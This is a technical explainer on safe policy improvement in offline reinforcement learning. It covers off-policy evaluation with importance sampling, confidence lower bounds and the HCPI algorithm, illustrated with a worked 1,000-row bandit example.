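# Safe policy improvement from logged data in contextual bandits and Markov decision processes

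## What does it mean to improve a policy safely from logged data?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions to earn reward. An organisation has repeatedly made the same kind of decision under an existing rule and recorded the results. Using only that record, it wants to find a better rule, with some assurance that the new rule will not do worse than the old one. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) names robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where learning by trial and error costs too much or puts people in danger.

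Logged data contains the outcome of each action taken, but not what would have happened under the other actions. A new policy can improve on the old one only where it acts differently, and that is usually where the data is scarcest.

### One-step decisions and sequences

Choosing which of three offers to show each visitor to a shop's website is a contextual bandit problem. The context is the information the site has about the visitor, the action is the offer, and the reward is 1 if the visitor buys and 0 if not. The offer shown to one visitor doesn't affect who arrives next. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each context, and its value V(π) is the expected reward from following it.

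When a doctor adjusts a patient's dose every week, this week's dose changes the patient's condition, which affects which doses make sense next week. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such problems. It has states in place of contexts and, for each state and action, a probability of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. The value of a policy is now the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. A contextual bandit is the special case γ = 0 (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*), so most definitions carry over from one setting to the other.

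Logged data are a fixed record of contexts or states, actions and rewards. The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the logged actions, and the propensity of a logged action is the probability that this policy gave it. The baseline policy, π_b, is the policy whose performance the new policy must at least match. The behaviour and baseline policies are usually the same, but a company could log data from a randomised experiment and still want to compare candidates with the rule it runs in production.

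Coverage is how well the log represents the states and actions that a particular policy would visit, so the same log can cover one policy well and another poorly. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it by dividing how often the policy would visit each state-action pair by how often the data-collection process produces that pair, then taking the largest ratio across all pairs. A ratio of 1 means that the policy and the data-collection process visit every pair equally often. A ratio of 100 means that the policy would visit some pair 100 times as often as the data-collection process does.

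### A log of 1,000 rows

The following dataset is small enough to work through by hand. It has three actions and only one context, so the website has the same information about every visitor. The baseline policy produced the log.

| Action | Baseline's probability | Rows | Successes | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 900 | 450 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.09 | 90 | 54 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

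The baseline's estimated value is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.09 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.512, which is also the average of all 1,000 rewards. Its standard error is about 0.016. The coverage ratio is 1.1 for the policy that always plays A, 11 for the one that always plays B and 100 for the one that always plays C.

An analyst who picks the action with the highest observed mean will switch every visitor to C and forecast a value of 0.80, more than 1.5 times the baseline's value. But that forecast is based on only ten rows. Eight or more successes in ten would occur about 17% of the time if C's true success rate were 0.60, the same as B's observed mean, and about 5% of the time if it were 0.50. If two of the eight buyers had not bought, C would have tied with B. C may really be the best action, but picking the highest mean gives a mean from ten rows the same weight as a mean from 900.

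### The winner looks better than it is

Suppose that all three actions have a true success rate of exactly 0.50 and that the counts are again 900, 90 and 10. Each observed mean is unbiased, so it averages 0.50 over many repetitions of the log. But the largest of the three averages about 0.576, because taking the maximum favours estimates that have erred upward. On average, the analyst would report a gain of more than seven percentage points where none exists. C would have the highest observed mean in a little over 40% of logs, despite having a hundredth of the rows, because its mean varies the most.

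*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect one of its names; it is also called the winner's curse. The overstatement is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. This pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation figures.

A longer log does not always fix this. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions, whose true mean rewards are 1 and 0, and normally distributed reward noise with variance 1. The log contains N − 1 rows of the good action and one row of the bad one, so it covers the best action almost perfectly. The good action's average falls below 1 with probability one half, and the bad action's single reward is 1 or more with probability at least 0.15. These events are independent,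 so the highest-mean rule picks the bad action with probability at least 0.075, however large N is. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to 0.3 for any log of at least 500 rows, although the best action makes up more than 90% of the data on average.

The running example is easier than this because C's count grows with the log, so 10,000 rows would contain about a hundred plays of C. But the example has only one context and three actions. With thousands of combinations of context and action, a longer log will often still contain some that occur once or twice, and maximizing the estimated value will select those whose observed rewards happened to be high.

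Testing the winner on fresh data removes the bias in a simple case like this one, where each estimate is a plain average. It is less reliable when the policy tailors its actions to individuals and the test uses a fitted model to predict outcomes that nobody observed. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of 55 *Management Science* papers reporting gains from learned policies had evaluated them with such a model. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The model-based method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published work on the problem. Splitting the sample does not fix this, because models fitted to each half can share the same systematic errors. The simulation does not show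 that the published gains were zero, and one of the original teams has since responded with estimates that avoid the model.

Safe improvement is harder when decisions come in sequence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) studies an agent on a 5×5 grid that starts in the bottom-left corner and tries to reach the top-right. At each step it chooses up, down, left or right. It moves as intended 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5%, and to each side 10%. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. With γ = 0.95, the baseline has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, which are roughly the values of reaching the goal with certainty after eighteen steps and after ten.

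The unconstrained method, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, estimates an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are the averages seen in the data, then computes the best policy for that MDP as if it were the true one. But the baseline tried some actions so seldom that even large datasets contained only one or two examples of them. For instance, the log might hold a single attempt to go left from some square, on which the agent happened to slip right, towards the goal. The estimated model would then give that slip a probability of 100%, although its real probability is 5%, and "left" would look like a more reliable way of going right than the action "right" itself. The square's inflated value also raises the estimated value of the squares leading to it, so the learned policy may head for that square from some distance away. Laroche and colleagues found that Basic RL beat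 the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies.

### What the guarantee promises

A method achieves safe policy improvement if it returns a policy π such that

V(π) ≥ V(π_b) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The tolerance ζ is the loss relative to the baseline that the user will accept, and the failure probability δ is the chance of a larger loss that they will accept. With ζ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 in the running example, the method may return a policy that sells to two fewer visitors in a hundred than the baseline, and one time in twenty the policy may do worse than that. Because ζ allows this slack, the new policy need not be an improvement, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same definition.

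Some of the literature defines safety relative to a fixed threshold instead of the baseline. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, lets the user choose the threshold and requires that the probability of returning a policy worth less than it be below δ. A user who knows the baseline's value can use it as the threshold to guard against doing worse than the baseline. In the running example, that value is unknown, and 0.512 is only an estimate. If the true value were 0.53, a policy worth 0.52 would meet a threshold of 0.512 but be worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues assume access to the baseline's action probabilities rather than its performance, and argue that this is more natural when the aim is to improve an existing policy.

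Chen and colleagues set a third goal: to come within ε of the best possible policy. The best policy is at least as good as the baseline, so reaching this goal also satisfies the baseline guarantee with ζ = ε. But a policy can beat a poor baseline and still be far from the best. Near-optimality also offers little assurance when the baseline is already good. If the baseline is 0.02 below the best policy and ε is 0.10, the new policy can meet its target and still be 0.08 worse than the baseline.

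All of these statements concern average reward, and none of them ensures that the system avoids dangerous states. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning and use it to mean protection against errors in the estimated model, rather than against hazards such as those met while exploring. A driving policy can have a higher value than the baseline and still put the car in a ditch more often, if the reward for arriving early outweighs the penalty for the ditch. Galesloot and colleagues note that baseline bootstrapping, which copies the baseline where data are scarce, does not by itself guarantee that the resulting policy avoids unsafe states. They add a shield, which removes an action if its worst-case probability of violating a safety requirement, over all the models that are plausible given the data, is too high. Unlike the reward guarantee, the shield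 requires a list of the unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible.

Returning the baseline satisfies the baseline guarantee for any data and any δ, because the baseline's loss relative to itself is zero. If the guarantee uses a fixed threshold instead, a method can satisfy it by returning nothing, and Thomas remarks that a method that always answers "No Solution Found" is trivially safe. A useful method must therefore also return good new policies reasonably often when the data support them.

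Thomas points out that when a safe method returns a policy, the user cannot conclude with confidence 1 − δ that this policy is good. The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the runs that return nothing. For example, a method that returns nothing with probability 1 − δ and a terrible policy otherwise has only a δ chance of returning a bad policy, yet every policy it returns is bad. It therefore helps to report both how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline and how often it returns a strictly better one, as *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method proposed there kept the first rate at or below 0.05.

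### Probability of what?

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" has two readings, and papers do not always make clear which one they intend.

Thomas uses the frequentist interpretation, in which the environment is fixed and the dataset is random. If we repeatedly collected logs of 1,000 rows with the same true success rates for A, B and C, the method would return an unacceptable policy on at most a fraction δ of those logs. This guarantee must hold whatever the true rates are, and it requires no prior beliefs about them.

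In the Bayesian reading, the dataset is fixed and the environment is uncertain. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over possible environments, updates it on the log, and looks for a policy that is acceptable with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The answer depends on the prior, and heavily so with only ten rows. Suppose the baseline's value is known to be 0.512 and the analyst's prior treats every success rate for C between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After eight successes in ten trials, the probability that C is worse than the baseline is about 4%. If experience with similar offers instead gives the analyst a prior worth forty earlier trials, half of them successes, the same ten rows leave that probability at about 25%. With ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05, the analyst may switch everyone to C under the first prior but not under the second.

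Laroche and colleagues define safe policy improvement in Bayesian terms and describe their own bounds as Bayesian. Other bounds use importance sampling, which reweights logged rewards by the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the propensities. Laroche and colleagues describe these bounds as frequentist, so two methods with δ = 0.05 may have different guarantees.

### What every method needs from the log

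All of these methods depend on some shared conditions, most of which appear in the set-up of Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*. First, the behaviour policy must have given some probability to every action the new policy would take, a condition called support, unless the method falls back on a worst-case assumption or on the baseline for unsupported actions. If the shop had a fourth offer that it never showed, no analysis of the 1,000 rows could estimate how well it sells. Second, the propensities must be on record, as they are after a randomised experiment, or the analyst must be able to estimate them. The same applies to the baseline's action probabilities, which Galesloot and colleagues estimate from the data in their experiments. Third, nothing outside the log may influence both the action and the reward. If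 staff had shown C only to customers they knew to be loyal, and the log left loyalty out, then eight sales in ten would reflect the customers as much as the offer. Fourth, the mechanisms behind states and rewards must not change over time. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, make this assumption and warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the assumption is only roughly true. They add that firms commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason.

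## How well can old data predict the value of a new policy?

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. A plain average of the logged rewards cannot do this, because it reflects the behaviour policy's mix of actions. In the running example, the average is 0.512 whichever new policy the shop is considering. To evaluate "always show B", the analyst has to give more weight to the rows where the behaviour policy showed B and ignore the rest.

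### Reweighting the log

Write μ(a|x) for the behaviour policy's probability of action a in context x. The importance weight of row i is wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ), and importance sampling estimates the new policy's value as

V̂_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ.

This estimate is right on average. In context x the behaviour policy picks action a with probability μ(a|x), so if r(x,a) is the mean reward of that action, the expected weighted reward is

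Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r(x,a) = Σₐ π(a|x) r(x,a).

The propensities cancel, so the right-hand side is the new policy's mean reward in that context. Averaging this over contexts gives V(π) without a model of the rewards.

For "always B", each B row has weight 1/0.09, or about 11.1, and every other row has weight 0. The 54 sales of B give an estimate of 54 × 11.1 / 1,000 = 0.60. But the 1,000 weighted rewards consist of 946 zeros and 54 copies of 11.1, and their standard deviation is about 2.51, five times that of the raw rewards. The standard error is 0.079, and the one-sided 95% lower bound under a normal approximation is 0.60 − 1.645 × 0.079 = 0.469. That is below 0.512, so this calculation does not show that B beats the baseline. The same arithmetic gives lower bounds of 0.471 for "always A" and 0.337 for "always C", so ranking the three policies by lower bound reverses their ranking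 by estimate.

The cancellation works only if μ(a|x) is positive wherever π(a|x) is. Suppose the shop wants to evaluate a policy that shows B half the time and a fourth offer, D, the other half. The log contains no D rows, so the estimate is half of B's 0.60, or 0.30, whether D sells to everyone or to no one. When rewards cannot be negative, missing support can only lower the estimate on average, so a lower bound stays valid. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) show this for their own bound in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. When rewards can be negative, the estimate can be too high or too low. Missing support can be detected by averaging the weights, which gives about 1 when support is complete but 0.5 here.

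### Trading bias for variance

Weighted importance sampling, also called self-normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

Suppose the log had happened to contain 100 B rows instead of 90, and 60 of them were sales. Ordinary importance sampling would then estimate 0.667, and the self-normalised version 0.60. The number of B rows depends on the shop's randomisation, not on how well B sells, so dividing by it removes noise. In the actual log both estimates are 0.60, but self-normalising reduces the standard error from 0.079 to about 0.052.

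Self-normalising biases the estimate. If a log has one row, its weight cancels and the estimate is the observed reward, which on average is the behaviour policy's value. The bias shrinks with more data, but in small samples it pulls the estimate towards the value of the policy that produced the log. This can mislead a safety check by making a candidate that is worse than the baseline look better than it is. Thomas warns that, for such a candidate, some approximate lower bounds may actually be bounds on the value of the best behaviour policy. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) likewise found that bootstrap intervals around self-normalised estimates inherit their bias and miss the true value more often where the estimates are poor. Self-normalising also hides missing support. It gives 0.60 for the policy that mixes B and D, as if D sold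 exactly as well as B.

A common summary of the noise is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². It is roughly the number of rows from the new policy itself that would give an equally good estimate. For the 1,000 rows, it is 900 for "always A", 90 for "always B", 10 for "always C", and about 327 for a policy that shows A and B equally often.

Doubly robust estimation reduces the noise in another way. It starts from a model r̂(x,a) that predicts the reward of each action, and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

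V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ].

If the model overrates B by 0.1, the first term is 0.1 too high for "always B", and the weighted errors average −0.1, which cancels the excess. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, as long as the propensities are correct and the model for each row is fitted on other rows. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) relies on this property and fits the model for each row on earlier rows only. If the propensities are estimated, a correct reward model can compensate for errors in them, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

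A good model lowers the variance. For "always B", a model that predicts 0 for every action gives ordinary importance sampling, with a variance of 6.31 per row. Predicting 0.30 for B cuts the variance to 3.58, and predicting 0.60 cuts it to 2.67, the lowest that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general limit as E[w² Var(R|x,a)] plus the variance of the new policy's mean reward across contexts. The second term is zero here because there is only one context. A model whose errors are larger than the rewards would raise the variance.

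With the best model, the standard error is again 0.052, and the normal lower bound for "always B" rises from 0.469 to 0.515. This is just above the baseline's estimated value of 0.512, so whether B appears to pass can depend on the choice of estimator alone. Because the margin is only 0.003, the result also depends heavily on the accuracy of the normal approximation.

### Why long sequences are harder

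In a Markov decision process, each data point is a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. Its importance weight is the product of the one-step ratios, π(a₁|s₁)/μ(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/μ(a₂|s₂) × …, where π is the new policy and μ is the policy that collected the data. The estimate is the average of each trajectory's total reward times its weight. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the analyst doesn't need to know them.

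The product of the ratios, which is the trajectory's weight, quickly becomes noisy as the number of steps grows. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with a fair coin at every step, and the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.6581. Each ratio averages 1, and its square averages about 1.1. If the steps are independent, the squared weight averages 1.1ᵀ after T steps, which is about 13,800 at T = 100. The weight still averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 117, and a typical trajectory, with 50 choices of each action, has a weight of only 0.005. Almost all of the average comes from rare trajectories with very large weights, so a million trajectories have an effective sample size of about 73.

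Thomas and colleagues saw this on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They generated 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps and scaled the total rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316. The largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

Per-decision importance sampling is a partial remedy. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because later actions cannot affect that reward. The estimator remains unbiased and helps when rewards arrive early, but it doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end.

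A different approach drops the product. Let d^π(s,a) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends on a state-action pair, scaled so that the shares add to 1. Then

V(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ (d^π(s,a) / d^μ(s,a)) · r ],

where the expectation is over pairs drawn in proportion to d^μ. Each transition now gets one ratio, which compares how often the two policies visit that pair. In the coin-tossing example, if the actions do not influence the states, this ratio is just the one-step ratio, and its square averages 1.1 instead of 13,800. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the best achievable variance then generally grows polynomially with the horizon, not exponentially.

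These estimators need more assumptions in return. The process must be Markov in the recorded state, whereas ordinary importance sampling also works when the log holds only partial observations and the policies act on those. The behaviour policy must visit every state-action pair that the new policy visits. A system can record propensities but not visitation ratios, so the analyst has to estimate the ratios. The usual method is to find ratios under which the flow into each state balances the flow out. This amounts to counting when there is a small table of states, but with many states it requires a family of functions that contains the true ratio or a close approximation, which the log cannot fully confirm.

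Evaluating the new policy in the estimated model also avoids the product. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtained much shorter confidence intervals with this approach than with the alternatives it tested. In small samples, though, the intervals could contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level implied when the new policy differed greatly from the one that collected the data.

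### From an estimate to a lower bound

Deciding whether a new policy is safe requires a number that its true value exceeds with probability 1 − δ. No useful method can provide one for arbitrary data. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that a hugely negative outcome with a tiny probability can lower the mean without appearing in the sample. This problem doesn't arise if the rewards are at least 0, because the weighted rewards are then bounded below too. The weighted rewards may still be very large, but large values missing from the sample only make the true mean higher than the data suggest. Lower bounds on a new policy's value are therefore easier to obtain than upper bounds.

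Classical bounds still suffer from the ceiling. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts an amount proportional to the largest possible value divided by √n, and on the mountain-car data it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. Empirical Bernstein, which uses the sample variance and divides the largest possible value by n, gave −129,703. Thomas and colleagues removed the dependence on the ceiling by cutting every weighted return X down to at most a threshold c. Cutting off large values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the truncated mean is also a lower bound on the original one. With Y = min(X, c), sample mean Ȳ and sample variance s², their bound is

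V(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)).

A low threshold discards real value, and a high one inflates the last term of the bound. The threshold must not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound on the rest. On mountain car, the best threshold was around 100 and the bound was 0.154, compared with an average of 0.191.

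The truncated bound is exact but conservative. In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compared it with two approximate methods. Student's t-test subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the sample mean and assumes that this mean is normally distributed. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times, recomputes the mean each time, and adjusts the resulting percentile for bias and skewness. The researchers drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with a long upper tail and computed 95% lower bounds in 100,000 trials. Such a bound should exceed the true mean in at most 5% of trials, and the truncated bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate was well below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the test with a million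 trials, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

The t-test is conservative here because a sample without large values has a low mean, and a sample with them has a high standard deviation as well as a high mean. But this gamma distribution has a skewness of only 1.4, compared with about 3.9 for the weighted rewards of "always B" and 11 for those of "always C", so the result is limited evidence about how the bootstrap performs on long trajectories.

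Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a bound that needs no truncation. With probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 2,

V(π) ≥ B · (V̂_SN − ε) − √(x/2n),

with negative values replaced by zero. The term ε measures how far the estimate would move if the behaviour policy redrew individual actions. The factor B corrects for bias: it equals 1 when the two policies coincide and shrinks as they diverge. The last term allows for chance in which contexts appeared. Since the propensities are known, a computer can simulate the first two quantities.

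In 100 simulated logs of 10,000 rows, with an effective sample size of 655, this bound never exceeded the true value. For δ up to 0.1, it was also considerably tighter than the three finite-sample bounds Kuzborskij and colleagues compared it with. They also used it to choose among three policies on synthetic data. With 5,000 rows, the policies it chose had an average reward of 1.000 over ten trials, compared with 0.896 for those chosen by the plain doubly robust estimate. But the proof assumes that in each context exactly one action has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, as when one label is correct. The shop's log violates this assumption because every offer sells to some visitors and not to others.

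All these bounds also assume that the analyst fixed the sample size in advance. Someone who recomputes a 95% bound daily and stops at the first good result has many chances to be wrong. Molitor uses a bound that holds simultaneously at all sample sizes, so the analyst may stop at any time. Its width contains ln(1.65/δ) + 2 ln(1 + ln S), where S is the running sum of squared deviations. The second term widens the bound to allow for continuous monitoring. For "always B" with plain importance weights, the lower bound is below 0.27.

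### Tighter bounds from 2025 and 2026

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) bases its lower bound on betting. To test whether the mean weighted reward could be as low as v, it uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with 1 and stakes a fraction b of their wealth on each row. A row with weighted reward X multiplies that wealth by 1 − b + bX/v. If the mean is v, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. If the gambler does reach 1/δ, the test rejects v as too low. The lower bound is the smallest v not rejected, after a correction for not knowing the best b in advance. The method needs no limit on the weights and no tuning, and its width depends on the standard deviation of the weighted rewards.

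Norbert Gaffke proposed a still tighter bound in 2005, but it had no proof until July 2026. His method adds one observation of zero to the sample, assigns all n + 1 observations random weights that sum to 1, and records the weighted average. The 5th percentile of these averages over many draws of the weights is the 95% lower bound. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, conjectured that an interval of this kind could be guaranteed valid and about as tight as Student's t. Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved Gaffke's conjecture for independent nonnegative data, without requiring an upper limit.

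*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method's bound is never looser than the corresponding betting bound when the rows are independent. For bounded data, the interval's width approaches that of the normal approximation as the sample grows. For yes-or-no data, the bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution exactly. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) computes the method's bound directly from counts when the data take only a few known values, as the shop's weighted rewards do.

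The table gives 95% lower bounds from the same 1,000 rows. The first four methods use weighted rewards. The truncated bound uses all the rows, with c set to the largest possible weighted reward.

| Method | Always A | Always B | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.443 | 0.288 | 0 |
| Betting | 0.435 | 0.348 | 0.15 |
| Student's t (approximate) | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.336 |
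| Gaffke | 0.471 | 0.475 | 0.399 |
| Clopper–Pearson on the action's own rows | 0.472 | 0.508 | 0.493 |

Gaffke's exact bound is tighter than the approximate t bound for B and C because the t bound is too conservative on data this skewed. The bound in the last row is tighter still because, like self-normalisation, it ignores how often each action happened to appear. This method works only for a policy that always plays one action in a single context. It gives 0.508 for "always B", so the earlier 0.515 exceeded the baseline's estimated value only because of the normal approximation.

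Gaffke's guarantee requires independent rows, which rules out logs from a system that changed its policy in response to earlier results. For such logs, Vorácek and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, adjust the bets after every observation. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, refine the bets so that in large samples the interval is as narrow as one from the normal approximation. With a randomised final threshold, their interval was the narrowest in their simulations, which included Gaffke's. To use their method, the analyst must know an upper limit on the weighted reward. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, replace that limit with a known bound on a moment higher than the second, which also suits data with no lower limit, such as doubly robust scores.

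When interval widths are this close to the normal approximation, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the weights. If every trajectory in the 100-step example earned a return of 1, the lower bound of a normal-width interval would be about 0.61 below the estimate, even with 100,000 trajectories.

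## How is a candidate tested before it replaces the baseline?

The lower bounds described so far hold for a policy that the analyst chose without looking at the data. An improvement method searches the log for a policy that looks good, so a bound computed from the same log is subject to the winner's curse. Suppose a method tests two policies on all the data at δ = 0.05 and returns one that passes. If both are worse than the baseline, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is then up to 9.75% if the tests are independent, and up to 10% if the two policies never pass on the same log. With a hundred independent tests, the chance can exceed 99%, which is an example of the multiple comparisons problem.

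### One search, then one test

High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, tests a single policy on data that played no part in choosing it. The user supplies the trajectories with their propensities, a performance threshold ρ₋ and a failure probability δ. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
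2. Search for one candidate using the training set. For each policy considered, predict the lower bound that the test set would give, taking the mean and spread from the training trajectories and the sample size from the test set. If some policies are predicted to reach ρ₋, choose the one with the highest estimated value among them. Otherwise, choose the policy with the highest predicted bound.
3. Compute the candidate's actual lower bound from the test set. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, and "No Solution Found" if it is not.

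The second step takes into account how likely a candidate is to pass the later test. In the running example, choosing the policy with the highest estimated value would waste the test on "always C", which has almost no chance of passing because it has so few rows.

With few trajectories, the search still tends to find policies that look excellent on the training set and then fail. Thomas and colleagues therefore limit how far the candidate may move from the initial policy by searching only over mixtures that follow a new policy with probability λ and the initial one otherwise. They choose λ by cross-validation within the training set. At λ = 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes with probability 0.4 can have any probability from 0.2 to 0.7 under the mixture.

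The guarantee has a short proof. Let π_c be the candidate and L its lower bound from the test set. Once the training set is fixed, π_c is fixed too, and the test trajectories are independent of it, so L exceeds V(π_c) with probability at most δ. The algorithm returns an unacceptable policy only when V(π_c) < ρ₋ ≤ L, which requires L to exceed V(π_c). The probability of an unacceptable result is therefore at most δ for every training set, and so also on average over training sets. The proof makes no assumptions about the search, which could use any learning algorithm. It does assume that the bound is valid, so the guarantee is only approximate with Student's t or the bootstrap.

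### What the 2015 experiments found

Thomas and colleagues used δ = 0.05 and set ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. On mountain car, the method using the truncated bound without cross-validation never changed the policy with 50 trajectories, but found improvements with 900. With cross-validation, it found improvements with 400. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

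They also ran the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new trajectories with the best policy accepted so far. The tasks were a 4×4 gridworld, mountain car, and a digital marketing problem, based on data from a Fortune 20 company, in which the policy chooses advertisements for web page visitors.

| Task | Trajectories per run | New trajectories between tests | Runs per method | Rate of wrongly accepted policies |
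|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | up to 1,400 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mountain car | up to 900 | 50 | 100 | below 0.6% |
| Digital marketing | up to 3,000 | 50 to 500 | 10 | 0 |

The bootstrap versions needed the least data, sometimes only 50 trajectories, and the truncated bound needed the most. With 200 mountain car trajectories and either approximate bound, a single search reached a normalised return of about 0.6. Repeated searches reached 0.7 to 0.86 because the later trajectories came from better policies.

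The marketing result is weak evidence of safety, because a method that went wrong in 5% of runs would still have a 60% chance of showing no errors in ten. The repeated runs also departed from the proof by keeping old test trajectories after accepting a policy, even though those trajectories had influenced later candidates. Thomas and colleagues expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the benefit of a larger test set.

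### What should the candidate beat?

In the running example, the baseline's estimated value of 0.512 is a difficult threshold to reach. The baseline itself would fail the test, because its 95% lower bound is 0.486.

Replacing 0.512 with 0.486 makes the test much easier, but passing it certifies only that the candidate is worth at least 0.486. The baseline's true value is probably higher, and may be much higher, so a candidate that passes could still be worse than the baseline. The exact bounds from each action's own rows were 0.508 for "always B" and 0.493 for "always C", so both would pass, even though the bound for C comes from only ten rows.

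Separate bounds certify an improvement only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the baseline's *upper* bound, which is 0.538. The normal lower bound for "always B" is 0.469, which is 0.069 too low. If each bound fails with probability at most 5%, the test wrongly certifies an improvement with probability at most 10%.

A paired test makes better use of the data by estimating the difference between the policies directly. Each row contributes

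Xᵢ = (wᵢ − 1) rᵢ,

where wᵢ is the candidate's importance weight. The baseline's weight is 1 because it produced the log. For "always B", each sale of B contributes 10.11, each sale of A or C contributes −1, and each row without a sale contributes 0. The estimated gain is (54 × 10.11 − 458) / 1,000 = 0.088. The standard deviation of the Xᵢ is 2.44, so the standard error is 0.077 and the one-sided 95% lower bound is

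0.088 − 1.645 × 0.077 = −0.039.

The test allows no loss, so B fails. For "always C", the estimated gain is 0.288 and the bound is −0.174.

If the success rates stayed the same, B would pass with about 2,100 test rows, since (1.645 × 2.44 / 0.088)² is a little under 2,100. A log split in HCPI's proportions would need about 2,600 rows in total. If the observed rates were the true ones, B would still pass only about half the time, because its estimated gain would fall below 0.088 in about half of all logs. An 80% chance of passing requires about 4,800 test rows.

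A good reward model can reduce the noise here too. If it predicts each action's observed mean, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.049 and the bound rises to about +0.007. This pass is not dependable, because error in the normal approximation could again account for so small a margin and because the analyst noticed B in the same data used to test it.

If no loss is tolerated, a policy that shows B to only some visitors also fails the test. When the policy shows B with probability λ and otherwise follows the baseline, its importance weight minus 1 is λ(wᵢ − 1), so every Xᵢ is multiplied by λ, as are the estimated gain, the standard error and the lower bound. At λ = 0.1, the gain is 0.0088 and the bound is −0.0039. The possible loss is a tenth as large, but the bound is negative for every λ above zero, so no mixture passes. With a tolerance of ζ = 0.02, mixtures up to about λ =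 0.51 would pass, but passing would certify that any loss is small, not that the policy is better.

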